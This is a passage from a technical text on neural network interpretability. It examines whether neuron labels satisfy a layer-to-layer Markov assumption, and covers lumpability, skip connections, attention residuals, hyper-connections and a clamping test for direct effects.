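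A ratio close to 0 means the feature accounts for nearly everything the neuron contributes, and a ratio close to 1 means it accounts for almost nothing. For example, a neuron might respond to both wheels and clock faces. A picture of a clock and a picture of a lawn have the same value of "wheel", since neither contains one, but swapping the neuron's activations between them changes the output if the network uses the clock response. The feature's value has to include its strength, because if the experimenter records only "present" or "absent", a neuron with one feature of varying strength will fail the test too.

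To test whether a single neuron encodes a feature, the experimenter needs pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They then patch the neuron alone, all the other neurons in its layer, and the whole layer, and compare the effects on the output.

| Neuron alone | All the others | Whole layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effect | No effect | Full effect | The layer's use of the feature depends on this neuron |
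| Full effect | Full effect | Full effect | The neuron is enough, but so are others |
| Partial effect | Partial effect | Full effect | The feature is distributed |
| No effect | Full effect | Full effect | The feature is in other neurons |
| No effect | No effect | No effect | The output does not depend on this layer for the feature |

The result in the last row can occur even if the neuron responds perfectly to the feature, because the information may reach the output through other layers, as with the six neurons for "an". The experimenter then has to patch neurons in several layers together. Trying every subset is practical for a group as small as six or twelve neurons, and it also exposes redundancy that single ablations do not reveal.

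Arora and colleagues switched Llama's answer from the capital to the state by changing a single neuron in layer 23. Patching the layer's other neurons with their activations from a question that asks for the state would show whether they can switch the answer too.

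## When the previous layer is enough to predict the next

Even if every neuron is labeled correctly, a layer-wise explanation still relies on the Markov assumption, which is that the previous layer is enough to predict the next. In a plain stack of layers, this always holds for the exact activations, but it can fail for the labels, which the explanation uses in place of the activations.

### Conditional independence

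Two quantities A and B are conditionally independent given a third, C, if

P(A | B, C) = P(A | C).

Once we know C, learning B doesn't change our prediction of A. Suppose three people whisper a message along a line, and the third hears only the second. The first person's words help us a lot in predicting what the third will say, but they don't help if we already know exactly what the second whispered. A sequence has the Markov property if each step, given the one just before it, is independent of all earlier steps in this way.

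Now suppose we know only that the second person whispered something about food. The first person's exact words become useful for prediction again, although the third person never heard them. Our description of the middle step is less detailed, even though who whispers to whom hasn't changed.

The usual measure of how much B still helps is the conditional mutual information,

I(A; B | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | B, C).

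H is the entropy, the average remaining uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The conditional mutual information is zero exactly when A and B are conditionally independent given C.

### Three claims about the previous layer

"Each layer depends only on the one before" can mean any of the following:

- The wiring claim is that no connection runs to layer l from any layer before l−1.
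- The activation claim is that, given all the exact activations h(l−1), earlier activations add nothing to the prediction of h(l).
- The label claim is that, given the labels c(l−1), earlier labels add nothing to the prediction of c(l).

Anyone can check the wiring claim by reading the network's design. In a plain feed-forward network, the wiring claim is true by definition, and the activation claim follows because the previous layer completely determines the next.

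The activation claim can also be true when the wiring claim is false. Suppose layer l also receives input directly from layer l−2, as it can through a skip connection in a residual network, but h(l−1) determines h(l−2) exactly. The extra connection affects the computation, but knowing h(l−2) doesn't improve a prediction of h(l) from h(l−1). The lack of improvement therefore doesn't prove that the connection is absent.

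A useful consequence of the activation claim is that information about the input can only shrink from layer to layer. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, write this "data processing inequality" for a network that sorts inputs x into categories Y:

I(Y; h(L)) ≤ … ≤ I(Y; h(2)) ≤ I(Y; h(1)) ≤ I(Y; x).

Here I(Y; x) = H(Y) − H(Y | x) is the information that the input carries about its category. Later layers may make the category easier to read off, but they can't contain more information about it than earlier ones.

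### Networks with random noise

Some networks contain randomness, for example because the training procedure switches off random neurons at each step (dropout). The wiring claim then no longer guarantees the activation claim. Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, write a noisy network as

X(n+1) = H_n(X(n), w_n, ξ_n),

where X(n) is the state of layer n, w_n its weights and ξ_n its noise. They prove that the layers form a Markov chain under two conditions: the noises of different layers are independent of one another, and each ξ_n is independent of the current and all earlier states X(0), …, X(n). The proof starts from the joint probability of all the states and all the noises. Given X(n) and ξ_n, the next state depends on nothing else. Because the noises are independent, their joint probability splits into one factor per layer. Averaging over each noise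 separately then leaves a product of terms P(X(n+1) | X(n)), which is what defines a Markov chain.

If the randomness in different layers is not independent, earlier layers can help predict the next layer even when the previous layer is known. Suppose a network adds the same random number ξ in two successive layers, so that X(1) = X(0) + ξ and X(2) = X(1) + ξ. No connection runs directly from layer 0 to layer 2. But subtracting X(0) from X(1) gives ξ, so someone who knows both can predict X(2) exactly, as 2X(1) − X(0), which is not possible from X(1) alone.

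Dropout satisfies the conditions if it draws a new random mask for each layer. People who try to explain neural networks mostly study trained ones with dropout turned off. For a plain network of that kind, the claim that the previous layer's activations are enough to predict the next layer's holds exactly.

### A label that loses what the next layer needs

The label claim can fail even in a tiny network without noise. Let u be 1 if a picture shows a front wheel and 0 if not, and let v be the same for a rear wheel. Each is 1 in half of the pictures, independently of the other. The first layer has one neuron, h1 = u + v, which counts the wheels. The second has one neuron, h2 = ReLU(h1 − 1), which is active only when both wheels are present. The explainer marks a neuron's feature as present when the neuron's activation is above zero, so F1 means "wheel" and F2 means "two wheels".

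| u | v | h1 | F1 | h2 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four equally likely inputs have F1 = 1, and one of these three has F2 = 1, so P(F2 = 1 | F1 = 1) = 1/3. If we also know that u = 1, only two inputs remain and the probability rises to 1/2; if u = 0, it falls to 0. The input layer therefore helps predict F2 even when we already know F1, the only label in the layer between.

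We can express this in bits. When F1 = 0, F2 is certain. When F1 = 1, which happens three quarters of the time, F2's two values have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so its entropy is 0.918 bits. The average is H(F2 | F1) = 0.689 bits. If we also know u, one bit of uncertainty remains when u = 1, which is half of the time, and none otherwise, so H(F2 | F1, u) = 0.5 bits. The difference, I(F2; u | F1), is about 0.19 bits. It would be zero if the explainer recorded the value of h1 instead of F1, because h1 determines h2.

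The labels also violate the data processing inequality. Let Y be whether both wheels are visible. The activation h1 carries all 0.81 bits of information about Y, F1 carries only 0.12, and F2 carries 0.81. If F2 depended on the picture only through F1, it could not carry more information about Y than F1 does. So when labels predict the category better in later layers than in earlier ones, the earlier labels must be missing information that the network passed on.

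A different threshold would also fix the example. If the explainer counted the first label as present only when h1 is above 1, it would match F2 exactly. DeepRED, the rule extraction algorithm from the first section, can do this because its decision trees set the thresholds in one layer to suit the tests in the next. But another neuron in the second layer might depend on whether there is any wheel at all, and then one threshold is not enough.

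Recording activations at several levels helps, but it may not remove the problem. Suppose h1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the next label is present when h1 exceeds 0.55. With two levels, split at 0.5, the recorded level doesn't determine the label for half of the inputs. With four equal levels, this falls to a quarter of the inputs, and with ten, to a tenth. Real neurons add up many activations, so the rounding errors add up too. For a sum of 100 activations with weights of 1, each recorded to the nearest tenth, the total is typically off by about 0.3.

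### When merged states still form a Markov chain

Replacing activations with labels is a case of what mathematicians call lumping, in which several states of a Markov chain are merged into one. In the notation of *Information-Preserving Markov Aggregation* (2013), the original chain is X_n, the merging function is g, and the lumped process is Y_n = g(X_n). In general Y_n is not a Markov chain. Kemeny and Snell found the condition under which it always is. Let A and B be any two groups of merged states, and let p_ik be the probability of moving from state i to state k. Then the sum

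Σ p_ik, taken over all k in B,

must be the same for every state i in A. In words, it mustn't matter which member of a group the chain is in, as far as the next group is concerned.

Their theorem is about chains that follow the same rule at every step. Each layer of a network has its own rule, but we can apply the same reasoning one layer at a time. In a network without noise, every p_ik is 0 or 1, so the condition simplifies to requiring that two activation patterns with the same labels in layer l−1 lead to the same labels in layer l. The example fails this condition because h1 = 1 and h1 = 2 share the label "wheel" but lead to different values of F2.

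The clusters that Konforti and colleagues found in their image classifier also fail it, since images from the same third-layer cluster went on to either car clusters or truck clusters. Their network had no noise, so the full activations of the third layer must have contained information that determined which, and the cluster label left it out. The mixed cluster doesn't show whether the clusters of the first two layers contain any of that information.

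The condition is stricter than the label claim if only earlier labels count as earlier information, because the claim can then hold even when the previous labels leave the next ones uncertain. Suppose the explainer of the two-wheel network had labelled only one property of the input, whether the picture was taken at night, and that this had nothing to do with wheels. That label would not help to predict F2, so the label claim would hold even though F1 leaves F2 uncertain. If the exact input also counts as earlier information, the condition and the claim are equivalent on the inputs studied. The input determines every later label, so it adds nothing to the previous labels only if they already determine the next ones.

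Kemeny and Snell's condition guarantees the Markov property for every starting distribution. Peng (1996) discusses a weak form of lumpability, in which the lumped process is a Markov chain for some starting distributions but not others. A network's starting distribution is the collection of inputs. If every picture in the wheel example showed either both wheels or neither, h1 would only ever be 0 or 2, and F1 would predict F2 perfectly. The same labels on the same network would then pass a test on one set of pictures and fail on another.

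If one earlier step is not enough to predict the next, two or more may be enough. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012) studies lumped processes that form a Markov chain of order k, where the next step depends only on the last k steps. Our example has order two, since u and v together determine F2. In any network without noise, an explainer can always go back to the input, which is sufficient. The resulting rule, "two wheels if front wheel and rear wheel", is correct. But because it refers to the input directly, a reader might wrongly infer that a connection bypasses h1.

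A label can lose information about the activation and still predict the next label perfectly. *Information-Preserving Markov Aggregation* measures this loss as the difference between the entropy rates of the original and the lumped process. For the first layer of our example, the corresponding loss is H(h1) − H(F1) = 1.5 − 0.811 = 0.689 bits. If the second neuron were ReLU(h1) instead of ReLU(h1 − 1), F1 would lose the same 0.689 bits but predict F2 perfectly, because both labels would mean "at least one wheel". Whether a label is good enough therefore depends on what the next layer does with the activation.

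### Networks as graphical models

Several statistical models of neural networks treat each neuron as a random variable that is either on or off. These models come closest to what a layer-wise explanation assumes because they combine binary states with the Markov property, which means that once the previous layer is known, earlier layers don't help predict the next.

Schlesinger (2017), in *A Connection between Feed-Forward Neural Networks and Probabilistic Graphical Models*, begins with a neuron whose output lies between 0 and 1, and reads this output as the average of a random variable z that is 1 with that probability. Replacing every hidden neuron with such a variable gives a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which. Its probabilities are

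p(y, z(1), …, z(L) | x) = p(z(1) | x) · ∏ p(z(l) | z(l−1)) · p(y | z(L)),

with the product taken over layers 2 to L. Every factor refers only to the layer before. Schlesinger adopts this restriction in a footnote, for readability, while the general model lets a variable depend on any earlier layer. Flach, Shekhovtsov and Fikar (2017), in *Generative learning for deep networks*, describe a layered model of this kind as a Markov chain whose state is the whole list of variables in a layer.

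The trained network, however, differs from the Bayesian network because it passes on the average of each hidden variable instead of drawing a 0 or a 1. Suppose z is 1 with probability 0.5, and the next neuron gives it a weight of 10 and has a bias of −8. In the Bayesian network, the next neuron's sum is −8 half of the time and 2 the other half. The S-shaped function turns these sums into probabilities of about 0 and 0.88, which average 0.44. In the trained network, the sum is 10 × 0.5 − 8 = −3, and the output is 0.05. Schlesinger treats the trained network as an approximation to the Bayesian one. Shen and Cremers (2020) develop a more general version in *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks*, and call their corresponding approximation coarse unless the weights are small or the neurons operate where their response is nearly linear.

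Because of this difference, the proof for the Bayesian network doesn't carry over to the label claim. If the first neuron's activation were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the next neuron's output would be 0.73 instead of 0.05, but an explainer with a threshold of 0.4 would call the first label present in both cases. The thresholded activations therefore leave out information that the trained network passes to the next layer. The Bayesian network's on-or-off states form a Markov chain because they include everything it passes on.

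Shen and Cremers also assume that the neurons in a layer are conditionally independent of one another given the layer's parents, which may include any earlier layers. Labels can break this assumption too. If we add a second copy of h2 to the wheel example, each copy is active with probability 1/3 given only F1 = 1. The copies are always active together, so the probability that both are active is also 1/3, whereas treating them as independent would give 1/9. An explanation that attaches a probability to each rule can therefore be wrong about combinations of neurons even if it is right about every neuron individually.

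### Dropped variables and memory

Physicists have long faced a similar problem. They can't follow every particle in a gas, so they follow a few quantities and try to write equations for those alone. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism from statistical mechanics gives the exact form of such equations. Venturi and Li applied it to the layers of a neural network.

A network with two neurons in each layer and no nonlinearity is enough to see the idea. Suppose the explainer follows neuron a and ignores neuron b, and the layers obey

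a(n+1) = a(n) + b(n)

b(n+1) = a(n) + ½ b(n).

Together, a and b have the Markov property. To write an equation for a alone, we have to replace b(n), which depends on a(n−1) and b(n−1), and so on back to the start. The result is

a(n+1) = a(n) + [a(n−1) + ½ a(n−2) + ¼ a(n−3) + …] + (½)ⁿ b(0).

The first term comes from the previous layer, as the Markov assumption requires. Venturi and Li call the corresponding term in their equation the streaming or Markovian term. The terms in brackets are the memory, which depends on every earlier value of a. The last term depends on the starting value of the ignored neuron. It is traditionally called "noise", though it need not be random, and it disappears if the explainer follows everything that matters at the start.

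No connection in this network skips a layer. The earlier values of a matter because they affected b, which is part of the previous layer. If the explainer adds b to the description, the earlier values of a are no longer needed to predict the next layer.

Venturi and Li derive their version of the equation for probability densities and average outputs, which obey linear equations even when the neurons are nonlinear. Their equation is therefore exact for real nonlinear networks. It has the same three parts, with a projection selecting what to keep, but they acknowledge that the memory and noise terms are hard to compute.

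If memory fades quickly, as it does in the example, where each earlier layer counts half as much as the one after it, labels from two or three layers might be enough to predict the next. Venturi and Li prove that memory decays with the number of layers if the network's noise is strong enough, but their condition requires a lot of noise. For evenly spread noise and very wide layers, the noise must range between about −(n + ½) and n + ½ at layer n, counting from zero, while the neurons' activations lie between −1 and 1. By the tenth layer, the noise would be about ten times as large as the signal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so memory may also fade in ordinary networks, though this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

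### How a missing feature can look like a skipped layer

The ignored neuron b is an unlabelled neuron. Real networks have many neurons without a good label, as the test by Bills and colleagues showed for GPT-2 XL. Even one missing label can matter. For example, a layer might have two neurons that copy u and v from the wheel example, and the next layer might have a neuron that is active only when both are. If the explainer has labelled only the first neuron, "front wheel" leaves the next label uncertain half of the time, and the rear wheel in the input removes all of that uncertainty. The input therefore adds 0.5 bits, but it would add nothing if the second neuron were also labelled.

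A polysemantic neuron can have the same effect. In the first section's example, the car neuron is active when at least two of window, wheel and body are present, and the wheel neuron also responds to clock faces. The explainer decides whether a label is present by looking at the picture. If one in ten pictures with a window but no wheel or car body shows a clock, the car neuron is active on a tenth of these pictures, although according to the labels it should never be. Two layers earlier, a neuron detects numerals arranged in a circle, and in these pictures it is active exactly when the car neuron is. Knowing about the numerals therefore removes all of the remaining uncertainty, about 0.47 bits.

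The numeral neuron influences the car neuron entirely through the wheel neuron. Someone who trusted the label "wheel" would wrongly conclude that the influence bypasses the layer between them, because they assumed that the wheel neuron represents only one feature.

The outcome also depends on how the explainer assigns the labels. Suppose the explainer applies the label "wheel" whenever the wheel neuron is active, whatever the picture shows. Then the previous layer's labels predict the car neuron correctly in this example, and the numerals don't improve the prediction. The label claim holds, although a picture of a clock is mislabelled "wheel". But if the neuron's activation is 1 for wheels and 2 for clock faces, and some later neuron responds only to values above 1, this way of labelling also fails, for the same reason as F1.

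Replacing the labels with the exact activations of the whole previous layer separates the two explanations. In the clock example, the numeral neuron then stops improving the prediction, because the wheel neuron's activation already contains everything the car neuron receives from the numeral neuron. If an earlier neuron still improved the prediction, better labels for the previous layer could not explain the improvement. In a network without noise, the earlier layer would have to have another path that bypasses the previous layer.

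## Direct influence from earlier layers

Most large networks today do have paths that bypass the previous layer, called skip connections. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

y_l = y_{l−1} + f_l(y_{l−1}).

Here y_0 is the input and f_l is the computation of block l, usually a few layers with a nonlinear function between them. Applying the formula three times gives

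y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_1) + f_3(y_2).

The fourth block reads y_3, so it receives the first block's output directly, along with whatever the second and third blocks computed from it. A transformer's residual stream works this way, which allowed the six neurons for "an" in the section on interventions to contribute to one prediction from six different layers.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, made the connections more explicit. Each layer of their image classifier, DenseNet, receives all earlier outputs side by side:

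x_l = H_l([x_0, x_1, …, x_{l−1}]),

where H_l is the computation of layer l. Five layers connected in this way have 15 direct connections instead of 5. Side-by-side storage keeps the outputs apart, which addition does not. If two layers write 3 and −1 to the same coordinate of a residual stream, later layers find a 2 there, exactly as if the layers had written 1 and 1. A DenseNet layer can distinguish the two cases.

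### What counts as the previous layer

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argue that layers in residual networks do not strictly depend only on the layer before. But the formula for a layer's output, y_l, refers only to y_{l−1}, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, list the previous state as the only input to a layer of a standard transformer. These descriptions are compatible because "the previous layer" can mean either what the previous block added or the whole sum after it.

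For a transformer, the whole sum means the residual stream at every position in the text. Each block computes the next residual stream only from the current one, so the complete streams form a Markov chain. The stream at one position is not enough to compute the next stream at that position, because attention blocks also read other positions.

The exact activations of the previous block's MLP neurons at every position don't determine the next block's input either. Suppose the streams for two texts are the same just before an MLP block, except that every number in the second is ten times as large. The block rescales its input to a standard size before the neurons receive it, so the neurons have the same activations for both texts and add the same output to both streams. That output changes the direction of the smaller stream much more than that of the larger one, so the next block receives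 different inputs for the two texts.

An explainer could therefore keep the Markov assumption by treating the residual stream as the previous layer. The stream has no privileged basis, though, so the explainer would have no meaningful units to label. Labelling neurons avoids this problem, but then the explanation has to include neurons from all the earlier blocks, the attention outputs, and the embedding of the current word or word fragment.

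### Where a neuron's input comes from

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write out this larger set of inputs for a single MLP neuron. The stream at one position is a sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have written to it:

x = Σ_s c_s u_s.

For an earlier neuron s, c_s is its activation and u_s is its list of output weights, which determines what it adds to each coordinate of the stream. An attention block collects information from different positions into a list of numbers, and each number likewise multiplies its own list of output weights. For embeddings and biases, c_s is 1.

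The model then normalises the stream. It subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, Z. The subtraction is linear, so we can apply it to each u_s in advance. If w_i is the neuron's list of input weights and b_i its bias, with the normalisation step's own learned constants folded into both, the neuron's sum before its nonlinear function is

z_i = [Σ_s c_s (w_i · u_s)] / Z + b_i.

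The product w_i · u_s measures how well the output of component s matches the input that neuron i responds to. Dividing each term of the sum by Z gives the direct contribution of one component. The formula is the same for a neuron in the first block as for one in the block just before neuron i's.

Suppose layers 1, 2 and 3 contribute 2.0, −0.5 and 0.8 to the input of a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1.5. The total is 0.8, so the neuron is active. Someone who counted only layer 3 would get 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 and predict that the neuron is silent.

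This calculation doesn't show that a prediction needs the first two layers. If their contributions were 2.0 and −0.5 on every input, they would cancel the bias, and layer 3 alone would be enough to predict the neuron perfectly. Earlier layers help only if their contributions vary in a way that can't be predicted from layer 3. For example, if layer 1 sometimes contributes 1.0 while the other two stay the same, the total falls to −0.2 and the neuron is inactive.

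The contributions are also not independent causes, because they are all divided by Z, which depends on the whole stream. In the example, the contributions before division might be 4.0, −1.0 and 1.6, with Z = 2. Now suppose another component writes a large output in a direction that the neuron doesn't read, so its contribution is zero. If this output raises Z to 4, the three contributions add up to 1.15 instead of 2.3, and the total is −0.35, which makes the neuron inactive.

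### How many inputs a neuron needs

Knittel and Pfister asked whether a small share of these inputs is enough to reproduce a neuron's behaviour. They ranked the inputs by how much their contributions vary:

R = (w_i · u_s)² Var(c_s / Z).

An input with a match of 2 and a variance of 0.01 scores 0.04, so it ranks below one with a match of 0.5 and a variance of 4, which scores 1.0. An input that never varies scores zero, which is correct if it acts like part of the bias. Because each score covers only one input, the scores can understate the combined influence of many small inputs that rise and fall together.

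To test the ranking, they kept the embeddings and the highest-ranked inputs for each neuron, replaced every other input with its average, and recomputed z_i. They tested all the MLP neurons in four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with about 490 million. They computed the averages and variances on one part of a varied text collection and took the test passages from another.

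Keeping 5 per cent of the inputs gave an AUC above 0.9 in most layers for detecting when a neuron was active (above 0.5). Keeping 10 per cent or more also gave a consistently high correlation between the real and recomputed sums. The ranking matters, because a random 25 per cent of the inputs gave an AUC of only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers. Ranking by the match alone did almost as well as the full score in three of the GPT-2 models, while ranking by variance alone did much worse.

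A neuron in the last block of the smallest GPT-2 has about 43,000 inputs, so even 5 per cent of them is more than 2,000. In the largest GPT-2, 5 per cent is almost 19,000. But most inputs are inactive at any given moment. If a tenth of the earlier neurons are relevant and a twentieth are active, only about 0.5 per cent are both, or roughly 170 neurons in the smallest model. Knittel and Pfister checked this in each model's middle layer by replacing all but the strongest 5 or 15 per cent of earlier activations with a typical inactive value. The recomputed sums were nearly as accurate as before. An explanation of one activation on one text could therefore be fairly short, but a rule that covers every text would have to be much longer.

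Knittel and Pfister also applied the selections to every neuron at once, so that errors in early layers affected later ones. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Moderate pruning barely changed it, whereas removing only a quarter of the inputs at random raised it noticeably. As they kept fewer inputs, perplexity eventually rose faster, and the selections' advantage over keeping the most variable neurons and attention outputs began to shrink.

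| Model | Share of inputs kept when the advantage began to shrink |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, two smaller sizes | between 10% and 5% |
| GPT-2, two larger sizes | around 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | between 25% and 15% |

The larger GPT-2 models needed a larger share, so it would be risky to assume the pattern holds in models hundreds of times their size. Qwen's figure is higher partly because its test was harder. Each of its neurons multiplies two quantities computed from the stream, and the intervention affected both.

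Knittel and Pfister say that their method finds sufficient inputs, not necessary ones, and that smaller sets may exist. In the tests of single neurons, they also took the divisor Z from the unmodified run, so the inputs they replaced could still affect the neuron through Z. The result is therefore about which inputs are enough to compute the sum, given the correct Z.

### Near and distant layers

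The inputs that Knittel and Pfister selected came disproportionately from the layers just before the neuron. They show this in a map of source and target layers but give no single figure for its strength. This preference does not mean that the previous layer is sufficient. A neuron in the last block of the smallest GPT-2 can receive input from 11 earlier MLP blocks, so if its selected neurons were spread evenly, about 9 per cent would come from each block. If the nearest block supplied twice that share, 82 per cent would still come from the other ten.

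An earlier layer's influence also depends on more than its distance. In the GPT-2 models, layers in the upper half supplied inputs to a wider range of later layers than those in the lower half did. Qwen's neurons relied more on attention outputs, especially in the early and middle layers. In three of the five models, later neurons used almost nothing from the first attention block. Knittel and Pfister didn't test how well a neuron's activation can be predicted when only the previous block's neurons are kept, which is the comparison needed to test the Markov assumption.

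Years earlier, Huang and colleagues had looked for the same preference in a vision model, a 40-layer DenseNet trained to classify small photographs. They measured the average size of the weights between each layer and every earlier layer in the same block. All the layers spread their weights over many earlier layers, including very early ones. The final classifier also used the whole last block but gave more weight to the feature maps produced late in the network.

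Two later studies found a clearer effect of distance. *Sparsely Aggregated Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports that the weights in a DenseNet decay with distance, and that this decay disappears in a design where each layer reads only some of the earlier ones. *Exploring Feature Reuse in DenseNet Architectures* (2018) varied how many preceding layers each layer could read, from 2 to 13. When this number was large, the layers tended to rely most on their nearest sources, especially in the last of three blocks. But weights alone are an imperfect measure of use, because a large weight on a map that is nearly always zero has little effect. Knittel and Pfister included the variance of the activations in their score for this reason.

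### Deleting a whole layer

Veit and colleagues tested dependence between layers more directly by deleting parts of trained networks. In a plain 15-layer network, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, grouped into 54 blocks, they removed one block's computation and left its skip connection in place. For most blocks, this did not noticeably change accuracy. Removing a block that reduces the size of the image maps lowered accuracy, but only modestly. The results were similar for a 200-layer residual network trained on larger photographs.

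They explain this by counting paths. At every block, information can go through the computation or around it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about a thousandth of the paths, but the network still classified around 80 per cent of the photographs correctly. A plain network has only one path through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

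The paths interact, because a block applies its nonlinear function to the sum of what arrives along them, so the count is not a number of independent influences. If 2 arrives along one path and −3 along another, ReLU turns the total, −1, into 0. Applying ReLU to each separately and adding the results would give 2. The comparison also slightly exaggerates the difference between the networks, because deleting a layer of the plain network gives the next layer a kind of input it has never received before, while the residual network's next block still receives the usual sum with one term missing.

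This resilience is consistent with the finding that a neuron needs thousands of inputs, provided those inputs come from many layers. Each layer then supplies only a small part of the total, and removing one layer may not change much. A network can therefore violate the Markov assumption at almost every neuron and still perform almost as well without a single layer.

### Newer designs with more paths

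An ordinary residual stream adds every earlier output with a weight of one, and no block can change those weights for its own input. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the sum also grows with depth, so each new output becomes smaller relative to the sum. Several recent designs let each layer weight the outputs of earlier layers differently.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the fixed sum with a weighted average that each layer computes for itself. In slightly simplified form, the equation in *Depth Memory* (2026) is

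a_l = Σ_i α_{l,i} v_i, where α_{l,i} is proportional to exp(q_l · v̂_i).

Here v_0 is the embedding, v_i is the output of layer i, and v̂_i is v_i rescaled to a standard size. Each layer l has its own learned list q_l. The weights α_{l,i} add up to one, so a layer can take most of its input from a much earlier layer and almost none from the one just before it.

Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues also propose a block version that sums the outputs within each group of layers. Later layers then select among these sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses groups of eight layers. Each attention or MLP module counts as one layer, so a group covers four transformer blocks.

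Hyper-connections take a different approach. The model keeps several residual streams side by side, and each block reads a weighted mixture of them, writes its output back with another set of weights, and mixes the streams with one another. If X_l is the table of all the streams,

X_{l+1} = A_l X_l + β_l F_l(α_l X_l),

where α_l holds the reading weights, β_l the writing weights and A_l the mixing weights. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 uses a design of this family and Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, so the new paths have already reached large production models.

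All of these networks have a Markov state, but in most of them it contains more than one running sum.

| Design | What a layer reads | Complete state |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stack | the previous layer's output | the previous layer's output |
| Ordinary residual stream | the running sum | the running sum |
| DenseNet, within a block | all earlier outputs, kept apart | all of these outputs |
| Hyper-connections | a mixture of the streams | all the streams |
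| Attention residuals, full | a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs | the embedding and all earlier outputs |
| Attention residuals, block version | a weighted average of the embedding, earlier group totals and the current partial total | the embedding and these totals |

In a transformer, each state has to include all the positions in the text. With full attention residuals, the state grows by one output at every layer, so calling it "the previous layer" would make the term too broad to be useful.

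### How much models use the new paths

Wang and colleagues trained networks of ten designs on the same text and with roughly the same number of parameters, about 400 million. To measure how strongly one layer affects another, they skipped layer s and recorded how much the update made by a later layer l changed:

C(s, l) = ‖d_l − d′_l‖ / ‖d_l‖,

where d_l is the layer's normal update and d′_l its update with layer s skipped. They also swapped pairs of layers and measured the relative change in the loss. The table gives the results for networks with 32 layers, leaving out pairs whose earlier layer is in the first quarter of the network, since the first few layers matter in almost every design.

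| Design | Pairs with C above 0.45 | Pairs whose swap changes the loss by more than 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-connections | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full attention residuals | about 16% | about 46% |

Later layers in the newer designs clearly depend more on particular earlier ones. The low figure for the standard transformer fits what Veit and colleagues found in image classifiers. But C does not separate direct from indirect influence. When layer 10 is removed, layer 20 may change because it uses layer 10's output directly, or because the outputs of layers 11 to 19 changed.

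In the networks with hyper-connections, the learned weights on the direct paths were largest between nearby layers but remained substantial over longer distances. In the block version of attention residuals, until the first group of layers was complete, each layer gave almost no weight to the group's partial total and in effect kept rereading the embedding. In the 32-layer network, this lasted for the first eight layers, so these consecutive layers passed almost nothing directly to each other.

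*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. Each attention or MLP block effectively used about two streams, and the most used stream changed with depth. Keeping only the three largest reading or writing weights for each word fragment raised perplexity by at most 2.7 per cent, but keeping only two raised it by 12 to 14 per cent.

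Stopping the streams from mixing in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity by only 1.9 per cent, so the second half of the model mostly carries its streams forward separately. Doing the same in layers 0 to 21 raised perplexity by 41 per cent, so the model needs the early mixing. That mixing hardly needs to adapt to the text, though, because replacing each early layer's mixing weights with their averages raised perplexity by only 0.2 per cent.

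That last result helps with explaining such a model neuron by neuron. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and don't transfer directly to several. But the sum for a neuron's input still works if each earlier output is multiplied by the weight with which it reaches the neuron's layer. For an output from layer i, this weight is α_l A_{l−1} … A_{i+1} β_i, whereas in an ordinary residual stream it is 1. If the mixing weights A are nearly constant, only the reading and writing weights still vary with the text.

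With attention residuals, the weights depend on the earlier outputs and always add up to one, so an output that closely matches q_l reduces the weights on all the others. A neuron can therefore stop activating because of a component that contributes nothing to its sum, as can also happen with the divisor Z.

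## Experiments that test dependence between layers

An earlier layer can influence a neuron through the layers in between or along a path that bypasses them. An experimenter can test for a bypass by holding the previous layer's activations fixed while changing the earlier layer's. The experimenter can also test whether an explanation needs the earlier layer by checking whether that layer's labels improve predictions of the neuron's label. A network can pass one test and fail the other, and the two results together help locate the problem.

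### The clamping test

Clamping means holding an activation at a recorded value while something else varies. To test whether layer l depends directly on layer l−2:

1. Run the network on an input x and record the activations h(l−1)(x) and h(l)(x).
2. Run it on another input x′ and record h(l−2)(x′).
3. Run it on x again, but give layer l−2 its values from x′ and hold layer l−1 at its values from x.
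4. Subtract the original activations of layer l from the new ones.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

In a plain network the difference is zero for every pair, because layer l receives only h(l−1), which has not changed. Any difference beyond rounding error means that some path from layer l−2 to layer l bypasses the clamped activations. The experimenter can measure the rounding error by running step 3 with x in place of x′.

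The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this kind of quantity a controlled direct effect. In simplified notation,

CDE_z = Y(x′, z) − Y(x, z),

where Y is an activation in layer l, x and x′ are the inputs that set layer l−2, and z is the value at which the experimenter holds layer l−1. In the clamping test, z = h(l−1)(x).

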